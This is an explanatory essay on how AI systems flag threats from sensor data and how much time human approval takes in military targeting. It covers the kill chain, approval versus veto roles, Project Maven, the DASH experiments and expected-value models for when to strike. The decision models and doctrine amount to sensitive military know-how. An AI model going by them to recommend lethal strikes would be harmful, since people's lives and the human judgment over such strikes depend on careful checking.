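# Decision time and human approval in AI systems that flag threats from sensor data

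## How a sensor reading becomes a decision

Armed forces, police and building owners use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for threats. The data arrive as a sensor feed, a continuous stream from a camera, radar, microphone, satellite or other instrument. Software scans the feed and, when it detects a possible threat, sends an alert to a person or another system for action. The alert may concern a vehicle near a front line, an aircraft on an unusual course, the heat of a missile launch or a gun in a school corridor. In many of these systems, a person must review and approve the alert before anything further happens.

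If a decision takes too long, a missile crew may leave before anyone can strike it, or a warning may reach a town after the missile does. But saving time often means checking less, and a person who clicks "approve" without time to look adds little protection. Whether a faster decision is better depends on what that person still has to find out.

### One truck and four findings

In a hypothetical case, a drone circling over farmland some way behind a front line records a truck that leaves the road and stops under trees. A vision model, a program trained on many labelled pictures, processes each frame of the video. It draws a rectangle around a patch of pixels and attaches a label and a confidence score, "truck, 0.87". The score can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked the model's scores against how often it was correct. The unit has set a threshold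 of 0.80, so an alert appears on an analyst's screen.

The analyst winds the video back and finds that the truck came from a building that intelligence reports list as an ammunition store. No friendly vehicles are in the area, and an intercepted radio message mentions a delivery. After six minutes the analyst reports an enemy supply truck loaded with shells. The commander and a legal adviser then check the truck's surroundings and see a farmhouse forty metres away with washing on the line. The options are to order a strike, choose a smaller weapon, leave the truck alone or wait for it to move on, and the commander decides to wait.

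People reached several conclusions between the sensor reading and the decision, and these are easy to confuse because the screen shows only one box. *Detection* means finding that something of interest is present in the data. *Classification* identifies what kind of thing it is, in this case a truck rather than a tractor or a shadow. A vision model can do both, with errors, because the picture contains the evidence for them.

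*Identification* is the judgment of what, or who, the detected thing is, including whether it is military or civilian. A model can supply part of this by picking out a make of truck or a painted marking, but two armies and a haulage firm may all drive the same make. The analyst in the invented case relied on the ammunition store, the radio message and the known positions of friendly vehicles, none of which appeared in the frame that set off the alert. A developer could train a model on pictures labelled "enemy truck" so that its output included the word "enemy", but the model would still be matching appearances.

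*Legal status*, or whether this is a lawful target, is even further removed from what the sensor records. The law of war protects an army ambulance even though it is a military vehicle, and a civilian truck can lose its protection while it carries ammunition to the front. Even if the truck is a lawful target, a particular attack on it may be unlawful because of the people in the farmhouse. No vision model can determine legal status from an image, because it depends on use, expected harm and military advantage at that moment. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, divides the work similarly in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks AI is very good at recognising targets, but wants people to judge military necessity and proportionality and to check the strike against the rules of engagement (the orders that tell a force when it may use its weapons).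 He also regards a model that cannot show the grounds for its output as a legal liability, because commanders must be able to justify a strike. This is a practitioner's opinion and not a test result, but it is consistent with the fact that legal status depends on more than an image shows.

The distinction between detection and identification long predates current AI. Danskine (2001), in *Time-Sensitive Targeting Model*, treated detection, location and identification as separate functions because different instruments are good at each. An AWACS radar aircraft detects and locates another aircraft simultaneously, but its crew must then identify it. The operators of a Rivet Joint, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, may recognise an emitter quickly but then need time to locate it. Danskine also listed three American errors: the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the shooting-down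 of US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In all three, people misidentified something that was really there.

According to Danskine, the rules of engagement set how certain an identification must be. Under strict rules, a crew may need to know that an aircraft is an enemy fighter, not just that it belongs to the enemy. Under permissive rules, a commander may treat any vehicle moving near a known missile site as hostile. An investigator who finds a vehicle logged as "hostile" should therefore ask whether someone observed something about the vehicle itself or only applied a rule about its location.

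### The kill chain

Military staffs arrange these judgments in a sequence called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The fullest public American account is *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for operations involving several services. The table applies its steps to the truck.

| Step | What people and sensors do | Result in the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
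| Find | Sensors search areas that planners have marked out, and staff judge whether a detection deserves a closer look | A possible target: a vehicle has stopped under trees |
| Fix | More sensors turn to it, to settle its identity and exact position | An identification, coordinates precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay |
| Track | One or more sensors keep it in view | Continuing assurance that this is the same truck |
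| Target | Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon | A decision to engage or not |
| Engage | The order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it; checks on identity continue | A strike, or a late cancellation |
| Assess | Sensors look at what happened | A first estimate of the damage, and perhaps advice to strike again |

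A vision model does most of its work in the find, fix, track and assess steps, while approval belongs to the target step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar division, in which finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely on sensors, while targeting and engaging rely on people and their decisions. They also warn that the target step can be slow because it has so many requirements to satisfy.

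The steps can overlap, and staff may have to repeat earlier ones. If the drone loses the truck behind a hill, they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again, because the truck that comes out may be a different one. The process also includes two kinds of identification. *Positive identification* is based on observed characteristics and is part of the fix step. *Combat identification* is a description of the object accurate enough to support a decision to engage. Crews must have it before they fire and keep it under review while they are firing. The legal check comes between the two, in the target step, so an officer who reports positive identification has not yet reported that an attack would be lawful.

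According to the manual, when a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew can find and fix a target almost at once, and the later steps may follow with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The chain may therefore be short because it involves fewer people.

### Expected and unexpected targets

Much of the time pressure depends on whether staff expected the target. *Deliberate targeting* deals with targets that staff plan for in advance. Some have a set time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning that staff have a plan but don't yet know when the target will appear. *Dynamic targeting* deals with targets of opportunity, which staff did not select for action in the current planning cycle, either because they left a known target off the list or because they did not know it was there. The truck under the trees is of this last kind. If the commander had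 expected supply trucks on that road and prepared for them, it would have been an on-call target, and much of the thinking would already have been done.

The manual applies the same general standards of care to planned and unexpected targets, but it accepts that staff may know an unexpected target in less detail when they engage it. A board or similar body has usually checked a planned target against the law and the commander's guidance. With an unexpected one, a few people may have to do the equivalent work in the short time before the target moves.

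The phrase *time-sensitive target* is narrower in this doctrine than it sounds. It means a target that poses, or soon will pose, a danger to friendly forces or civilians, or that offers a very valuable and fleeting opportunity, and for which the joint force commander is willing to set aside sensors and weapons or divert them from other work. Only that commander, who heads the whole multi-service force, may put a target in the category, after weighing and accepting the higher risk of acting fast. The usual example is a mobile ballistic missile launcher: staff know that it exists and have planned for it, but do not know where it is. So a target does not become time-sensitive just because it is about to drive away. An ordinary supply truck that is about to leave is a fleeting target, and an analyst or a piece of software cannot promote it by marking it urgent. (The manual also has "sensitive"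 targets, which need review by the President or the Secretary of Defense because of their possible political or civilian consequences. A target can be both.)

### Approval, veto and no human decision

The possible human roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under *approval*, the system acts only if a person consents. Under a *veto*, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. Under *full autonomy*, the system chooses and acts without a person taking part in the individual decision. If an analyst's screen freezes for a minute, the freeze delays a strike under approval but lets it proceed under a veto.

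The corresponding U.S. categories come from a Department of Defense policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised* system is a type of autonomous weapon system in which the operator can step in and end an engagement, so an autonomous weapon may still have a person watching it.

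An operator can also select the target well before the weapon acts. A homing missile that finds its own way after launch is semi-autonomous if the operator picked the target and can expect the missile to encounter nothing else. The directive allows the operator to pick a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes a hard case for this rule. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, because the approval was for an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

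Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" and "on the loop". Just Security matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous systems, where the operator must approve an action, and the second to operator-supervised systems, where the operator can veto it. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Crifasi wants commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop", though the term more commonly means they would have only a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. It is safer to write down what the system does when the operator doesn't respond than to rely on either set of terms.

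The same drone could run with or without an operator approving each target, depending on its software settings and the orders in force that day. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target. American policy allows either arrangement. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it does not contain the "human in the loop" requirement that officials often cite. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the current wording is worth checking in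 any live case.

### Software that only recommends

The software in the truck example is a *decision-support system*, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The US military's Maven Smart System is a prominent example. Such a system can cover most of the kill chain. Eshel's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* describes a 2021 US Army exercise that linked 15 sensors and 19 weapon systems. One program translated the sensors' data into a common form, and a second searched the data for targets. A third matched targets to weapons and offered the commander dozens of combinations for each target. After the commander chose, a fourth program sent the order. Eshel reports that the whole sequence took a few seconds.

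Formally that is approval, since nothing fired until the commander chose. But the commander had only a few seconds to do what the analyst and the legal adviser did about the truck, and the options on the screen all concerned how to strike. The exercise is good evidence that software can pass a target along quickly, but not that the commander could have noticed a wrong one.

The rules also fit decision-support software poorly, because the directive covers only weapon systems. It applies when a weapon's own software points out possible targets to its operator. It may well not apply to headquarters software that does the same job but leaves the firing to another unit, even though that software's output can influence far more strikes. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on a commander's behalf.

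### The same sequence in a school

The same steps occur outside the military. Suppose a school connects its cameras to a model that flags guns. A camera records a pupil in a corridor, the model draws a box around the pupil's hand with the label "gun, 0.83", and an alert goes to a reviewer. The model has supplied a detection and a classification. The reviewer still has to identify the object, which could be a pistol, a toy or the handle of an umbrella, and may need the next few seconds of video or a call to the front office to do so. Even a real pistol may belong to a police officer who works in the building. Someone then has to decide what response the finding justifies, such as a quiet question, locking the building or sending armed officers.

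The school also has to choose the reviewer's role. It can require approval, where an alert goes to the police only after the reviewer confirms it, or allow a veto, where the alert goes to the police at once and the reviewer can cancel it. With a veto, a cancellation helps the pupil only if the officers receive it before they get to the corridor.

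## Measuring where the time goes

Whether a cancellation reaches the officers in time depends on latency, the time between two stated events. A supplier might tell the school that its system takes three seconds, while a parent counts four minutes. Both can be right if the supplier measured until the alert left the server and the parent measured until somebody acted. Military claims about faster targeting differ in the same way, and many are made without specifying either event.

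### Start and stop events

Around 2002 the US Air Force wanted to deal with fleeting targets in ten minutes, but people timed those ten minutes differently. General John Jumper, then head of the service, counted from when a sensor spots a target until a "shooter", such as an aircraft, locks on to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002). *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), from the same magazine, describes the aim as striking the target within ten minutes, which adds the release and flight of the weapon. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005), which modelled the process for the Air Force, defines it as running from when the target is identified until the engagement is approved, leaving out both the search and the attack.

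A staff could therefore approve a strike in eight minutes and still miss the target because the nearest aircraft was too far away. Major General Daniel Leaf, then in charge of the Air Force's operational requirements, told the magazine that no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is twenty minutes from the target.

Once the two events are fixed, the time between them can be divided into sensing, transmission, machine processing, waiting and human review. Waiting is the easiest to overlook. If a log records only when a case reached the reviewer and when the reviewer clicked "approve", a fifteen-minute entry may mean fifteen minutes of study, or three minutes of study after twelve in a queue. A third time stamp, for when the reviewer opened the case, separates waiting from review. Newman and colleagues recorded waiting time and working time separately for each position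 in their model. The distinction matters because adding a second reviewer can shorten the queue without making the reviews less careful.

An average also doesn't show how long the slow cases take. In a sample simulation run, Newman and colleagues reported a minimum of 8.12 minutes, an average of 19.56 and a maximum of 29.40. If a missile crew stays in place for 25 minutes, an approval that takes the average time will come soon enough, but some approvals will come after the crew has left. A useful report would give the time within which nine cases in ten finish. It would also count the cases that staff abandoned, because dropping the slowest cases lowers the average.

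Latency is easy to confuse with data age, throughput and accuracy. Suppose a satellite photographs what looks like a missile launcher at 9:00, the picture reaches the ground at 11:00, software flags it at 11:01 and an officer approves a strike at 11:05. The latency from alert to approval is four minutes, but the data is two hours and five minutes old at approval, and the launcher may have moved. If the headquarters adds nineteen more officers who work in the same way, its throughput rises twentyfold while the latency and data age stay the same. None of these figures measures accuracy, which depends on whether the object was in fact a launcher.

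### A 60-minute chain

Suppose a chain takes 60 minutes from the first image to approval, and new software cuts the analysis from 40 minutes to one.

| Part of the chain | Before | Share of total | After | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 40 min | 67% | 1 min | 5% |
| Transmission | 5 min | 8% | 5 min | 24% |
| Human review | 15 min | 25% | 15 min | 71% |
| Total | 60 min | 100% | 21 min | 100% |

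The analysis is forty times as fast, but the whole chain is not quite three times as fast. Even if the analysis were instant, the chain would still take 20 minutes. The reviewer does the same work as before, but the review now takes up nearly three-quarters of the total time, up from a quarter. Halving the review time would now save more than a third of the total, compared with an eighth before, so anyone told to make the chain faster still will look at the reviewer first. Whether 15 minutes is too long depends on what the reviewer finds in that time, such as a farmhouse next to the truck, which these figures don't measure.

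The table also assumes that cases arrive one at a time. A reviewer who needs fifteen minutes per case can handle four an hour. If the faster analysis sends ten an hour, about six will be waiting after the first hour, and the next to arrive will wait roughly ninety minutes. That case takes about 111 minutes in all, much longer than under the old system. Newman and colleagues call this "moving the bottleneck" and warn that a new tool can perform very well and still bring no net gain.

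Total times also don't show whether a time saving came from faster transmission or from less checking. Leaf described two training flights from around the time of the 1999 Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots needed about ten minutes to find a target from spoken directions ("Do you see this bridge or this building?"), while American F-16 pilots with a basic data link found and attacked theirs in less than a minute. The link sped up transmission without reducing any checks. In Afghanistan, the Air Force sent live video from Predator drones straight to AC-130 gunships, so that crews could open fire at once instead of first flying preparatory passes. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that analysts would previously have filtered that information before it reached the crew, so the direct feed removed a review as well as a delay.

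### What became of the ten-minute goal

The goal grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots took longer to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers than the launcher crews took to fire and drive off. By 2002 the Air Force could cite a B-52 strike that hit Taliban troops and tanks 19 minutes after a controller on the ground measured their position. Conditions were favourable because the target was in plain view, the controller was close enough to identify it, and the rules already allowed him to call a strike on tanks in that area. By contrast, approving fixed targets in the Kosovo war took an average of 14 days because more than a dozen governments had a vote, a delay that better software would have done little to shorten.

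There is little evidence of how quickly the Air Force struck targets in Iraq in 2003. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, put the time to hit a time-sensitive target at as little as twenty minutes but usually nearer an hour, without publishing the data behind it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Military Operations* (2004) that better networks had shortened analysis and decisions, but that the extent was unclear because the Pentagon had no detailed measures. The services kept separate databases and defined basic quantities differently, and during the war in Afghanistan one headquarters received mission reports in at least 23 formats. GAO also found that damage assessment could not keep up with the faster strikes, so part of the delay had moved to after the strike.

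The ten-minute goal also applied to only a small part of the war. Newman and colleagues cite an Air Force report that counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, while planners nominated some 30,000 targets in all. Most targets went through deliberate planning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the traditional planning cycle for daily air sorties at 72 hours. People who claim that AI has cut targeting "from days to minutes" may just be comparing a planned target with an unplanned one.

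### Project Maven and its users

When the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, its main difficulty was that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Some of it was never seen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes the project's first director, Drew Cukor, as recalling that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was speaking from memory rather than citing a measurement, but if his figures are roughly right, software could save most of an analyst's day without reducing the time spent on analysis.

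The project's best-known product is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds. Its map combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Artillery staff write in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that after a satellite passes over and a model processes the picture, the detections appear as a new layer on the map for the whole staff at once.

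The user can check the model's label, select the target and ask which aircraft or guns could reach it. The software ranks them, and the user compares time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. Approval also runs through the software, which passes the request up the chain of command. Since late 2024 the system has included Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. With it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can list targets by type, rank them by importance and have the software go through damage reports. (The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and ordered its suppliers to remove Claude.)

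In the case of the truck under the trees, an analyst with Maven might have seen the ammunition store, the radio message and the friendly positions on one screen, instead of asking for each in turn. Somebody would still have had to notice the washing line. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven can also reduce data age. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Stanley says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with detections already marked. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

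The most repeated claim about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with its suppliers. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. She studied how the Army built the system and deliberately left out operational details. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "performance" meant speed, the number of targets or something else. It is also unclear who was counted among the 20, since Probasco saw company engineers working alongside the soldiers and at least 21 companies contributed software.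 The claim compares staff numbers and does not establish that any single target moved through the chain faster.

Army leaders also hoped that Maven would enable units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If all 20 people did nothing else and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco does not report that anyone reached this rate. She reports that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling, and that changes in the weather had made one algorithm perform worse, but no accuracy figures are public.

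### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force published more numbers from three experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, companies and an in-house team quickly wrote planning software, and the organisers compared it with military crews in simulated battles. The software handled only steps that come after detecting a target in sensor data, such as choosing a weapon for a target that somebody had already identified.

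| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon to an identified target | Write a plan that may combine air, space, cyber and other forces |
| People alone | No time published | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| With software | Average decision time cut sevenfold | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute; best tool 97% viable |
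| Software errors | "On par" with human error | "On par" officially, though a general said some plans would not work | No figures published for the other tools |

DASH 1 had the clearest design. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that American and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with them. The sevenfold gain is in the decision time of people and software together, so it should include at least some of the time people spent on the software's suggestions. However, every crew worked without the software first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the software could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

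The DASH 2 results show different gains in throughput and latency. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain in throughput by dividing the software's plans per second by the crews' plans per second. Latency fell from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, a 120-fold gain. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If a commander spent a minute on each, ten machine plans would take just over ten minutes from start to finish and three human plans would take nineteen, so the software would be less than twice as fast.

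That check mattered because some of the plans were wrong. The Pentagon release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that the software was as accurate as the crews, although in one case only 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid. It adds that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that figure to more than 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud. A tired officer could easily miss such an error, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target are all real and only the combination fails. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems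 in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output.

In DASH 3 the software also seemed to beat people on quality. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the crews'. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, qualified this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their usual training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could read them. Ohlund also said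 that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing such a plan is one of 13 steps towards an executable one.

Even with those qualifications, the experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, and that its plans are sometimes at least as good. They provide little evidence about how long a competent person needs to find the bad plans.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

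Central Command (CENTCOM) said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a fact sheet reported in New Kerala's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* (2026). CSIS writes that Maven helped, and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) that Maven cut one unit's times from hours to minutes. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that would continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

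| Claim and who made it | Baseline | What the number counts | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hours to minutes" (Whitworth) | The same unit's earlier times, without figures | Latency from sensing to engagement in one exercise | None |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (CENTCOM) | None | Targets struck | None |
| Tenfold increase (CSIS) | The time before Maven, without a figure | Targets that forces could strike in a day | None |
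| A further fivefold increase from language models (an anonymous official, quoted by CSIS) | Apparently Maven with vision models only | "Targeting speed", without start or stop events | None |
| Up to 90% of analysts' time saved (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) | Searching images by hand | Working time in one step | 70% of enemy equipment identified; no false-alarm rate |
| Options "within seconds" (Department of War) | None | Intended latency until options appear | None |

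CENTCOM counted targets actually struck, so its figure is firmer than an estimate of how many a system could process. But it doesn't isolate the effect of Maven, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets staff have prepared in advance. The United States chose when this war began, so planners could have finished much of that preparation beforehand. The later drop in the daily average is consistent with this, though a shortage of weapons or worthwhile targets could also explain it. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, or some 460 a day, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, or about 380 a day. The count also doesn't separate correct strikes from mistaken ones, which matters for the strike at Minab that a later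 section examines.

The tenfold claim is harder to accept. It implies that before Maven, American forces could strike only about 100 targets a day. But coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties over Iraq on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may attack several targets or none, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a limit near 100 would mean that about ten sorties went to each target. The claim may instead concern how many new targets staff could find and prepare in a day, or how many each analyst could handle. CSIS does not explain how it arrived at the figure.

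The 90 per cent cut that Ukraine reports applies only to the analysis step. In the 60-minute chain, the same cut would save 36 minutes and leave 24, a 60 per cent reduction overall. The ministry also says that an observer, a headquarters and a gun crew used to need 15 to 20 minutes or more to coordinate fire by hand, but it doesn't publish a new time measured between the same start and end points.

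The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously and says that commanders will make every decision. It aims to give them target options "within seconds" but has not said when it starts counting. The count could start when a sensor records something, when a report reaches a database or when a commander asks a question, and in the last case the information might already be days old. Accuracy may also be hard to track. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a defence intelligence official from outside the programme, who says that many offices are building their own agents and that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

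## What delay costs and what haste costs

Software that produces options "within seconds" leaves a commander with minutes to spare. The commander can strike sooner, or can strike when the force would have struck without the software and use the extra minutes for checking. The better choice depends on how soon the opportunity will disappear and whether another check could reveal a mistake.

### What sets the deadline

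When an officer says there is no time for another check, a reviewer should ask what will happen when the time runs out. Sometimes the deadline is physical. In air defence, there is usually a missile in flight that will arrive within minutes whatever anyone decides. Distance can also set the deadline when the nearest aircraft is far away. The US Air Force solved part of this problem by arming its Predator drones, so that the aircraft watching a target could also fire at it. A commander with no armed drone overhead still has to allow for the flight time.

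In other cases the deadline depends on when the target moves, as when a launcher crew drives off or a meeting breaks up. Staff can only estimate when this will happen, and may guess too early or too late. The estimate matters less if a sensor can stay overhead. General Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone can wait above a hidden target until the target comes out again. Missing one chance to strike may then do little harm, provided the drone keeps the target in view.

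The remaining deadlines come from one's own side. A headquarters may want a decision before its evening briefing, or have a rule that strike requests expire after a set time. The Air Force's ten-minute goal was this kind of deadline whenever the target was likely to stay for an hour. A commander can change only these deadlines by order, so it matters that people don't present them as facts about the enemy.

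Delays can also come from one's own side, and some are wasteful. Leaf thought that satellite-guided bombs could hit fleeting targets within ten minutes if the Air Force got rid of "time that is administrative in nature", for example by letting machines pass coordinates to each other. Retyping coordinates adds no information about a target, while checking for civilians nearby can, though a log may record both as "processing".

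### A model of waiting

Suppose that objects of a certain type stay in place for 30 minutes on average, and that their stays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an object is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long it has already been there. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/30), which is 94 per cent after 2 minutes and 51 per cent after 20.

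Suppose also that the staff use the time well. After 2 minutes they would wrongly identify 20 per cent of the objects they propose to strike, and after 20 minutes only 5 per cent. The value of acting at time *t* is

exp(−*t*/30) × [(1 − error) × benefit − error × harm]

where "benefit" is the value of striking a real threat and "harm" is the cost of striking the wrong people. If the object has gone, nobody strikes and the score is zero. With the benefit fixed at 1, the results depend heavily on the number chosen for harm.

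| Harm of a wrong strike | Score for acting at 2 minutes | Score for acting at 20 minutes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | Act early |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | Wait |
| 10 | −1.12 | 0.23 | Wait |
| 20 | −2.99 | −0.03 | Do not strike at either time |

The sensors, the software and the target are the same in every row. The ranking changes because somebody has decided that killing the wrong people is ten times as bad as killing the right ones is good, rather than equally bad. It switches at a harm of about 1.6. Above 19, even the better-informed strike does more harm than good on average, and the staff should either find better evidence or leave the object alone. A headquarters that counts only the targets it missed has in effect set the harm at zero, which always makes the fast option look good.

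Under the formula, the chance that an object will soon leave is a reason to act early only if the early strike was worth making in the first place. If the average stay drops from 30 minutes to 10 and the harm is 10, the score for waiting falls from 0.23 to 0.06, but acting early still scores −0.98. The formula multiplies everything else by the chance that the object is still there, so a shorter stay can reduce the value of waiting but can't make a bad strike worth making.

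Real stays often don't follow the exponential distribution the model assumes. If a launcher crew works to a drill and nearly always stays for 25 minutes, a 20-minute wait barely reduces the chance to attack, but a 30-minute wait almost always loses it. The error rates are invented, and officers in the middle of a case rarely know their own. The model scores leaving the object alone as zero, though a launcher left alone may fire at a town. A user can allow for that by raising the benefit (only the ratio of harm to benefit affects the ranking), but the formula doesn't account for a missile fired during the wait. An attack with a positive score may still be unlawful.

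A less obvious weakness is that threats and harmless objects leave at the same rate in the model. If 80 of 100 objects are launchers that stay for 30 minutes on average and the other 20 are decoys that never leave, about 41 launchers and all 20 decoys remain after 20 minutes. The share of decoys has then risen from a fifth to a third. Staff who wait without learning anything may therefore end up with a worse set of targets than they started with.

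### When to stop looking

The model compares two fixed times, but a reviewer can usually decide after each new piece of evidence whether to look again. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out the general theory of such decisions in the 1940s. He was originally working on factory inspection, where an inspector who tests items one at a time wants to stop as soon as the batch is clearly good or clearly bad, instead of always testing a fixed number.

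Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two rival explanations. After each observation, the inspector works out how much more probable that observation is under the first explanation than under the second, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. The inspector accepts the first explanation if the product reaches an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing. If the inspector will tolerate a 5 per cent error rate in each direction, the limits are roughly 19 and 1/19. Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

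Suppose a reviewer must decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a tanker lorry, and starts with even odds. Each look takes five minutes and gives the result "launcher" for 80 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of tankers. A "launcher" result therefore multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by four, and a "tanker" result divides them by four. Two "launcher" results in a row raise the odds to 16 to 1, which is still below Wald's upper limit, and a third raises them to 64 to 1, which is above it.

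Unlike the goods Wald's inspector checked, the vehicle under review may drive away, so each look risks losing the chance to strike. The next table again assumes an average stay of 30 minutes and a harm of 10. It compares acting at once with taking exactly one more look and then deciding whether to strike.

| Answers of "launcher" so far | Odds | Chance that it is a launcher | Score for acting now | Score for one more look |
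|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | −1.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 0.83 | 0.70 |

After one answer of "launcher", the strike is a bad bet and the reviewer should look again. After two, it is a reasonable bet, but a third look is still worth the delay because an answer of "tanker" would stop the strike. After three, a fourth look can't change the decision. Even if the answer were "tanker", the odds would be 16 to 1 and the strike would still go ahead, but the launcher would have had five more minutes to leave. So a check is worth waiting for if some result would change the decision and that result is likely enough to justify the delay.

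Danskine wrote that identification must become more precise as the risk of unintended consequences rises, which is a related point made without the arithmetic. In this example, a strike scores above zero only when the odds of a correct identification exceed the ratio of harm to benefit. At a harm of 10, the reviewer needs odds better than 10 to 1, and at a harm of 20, the second answer would no longer be enough.

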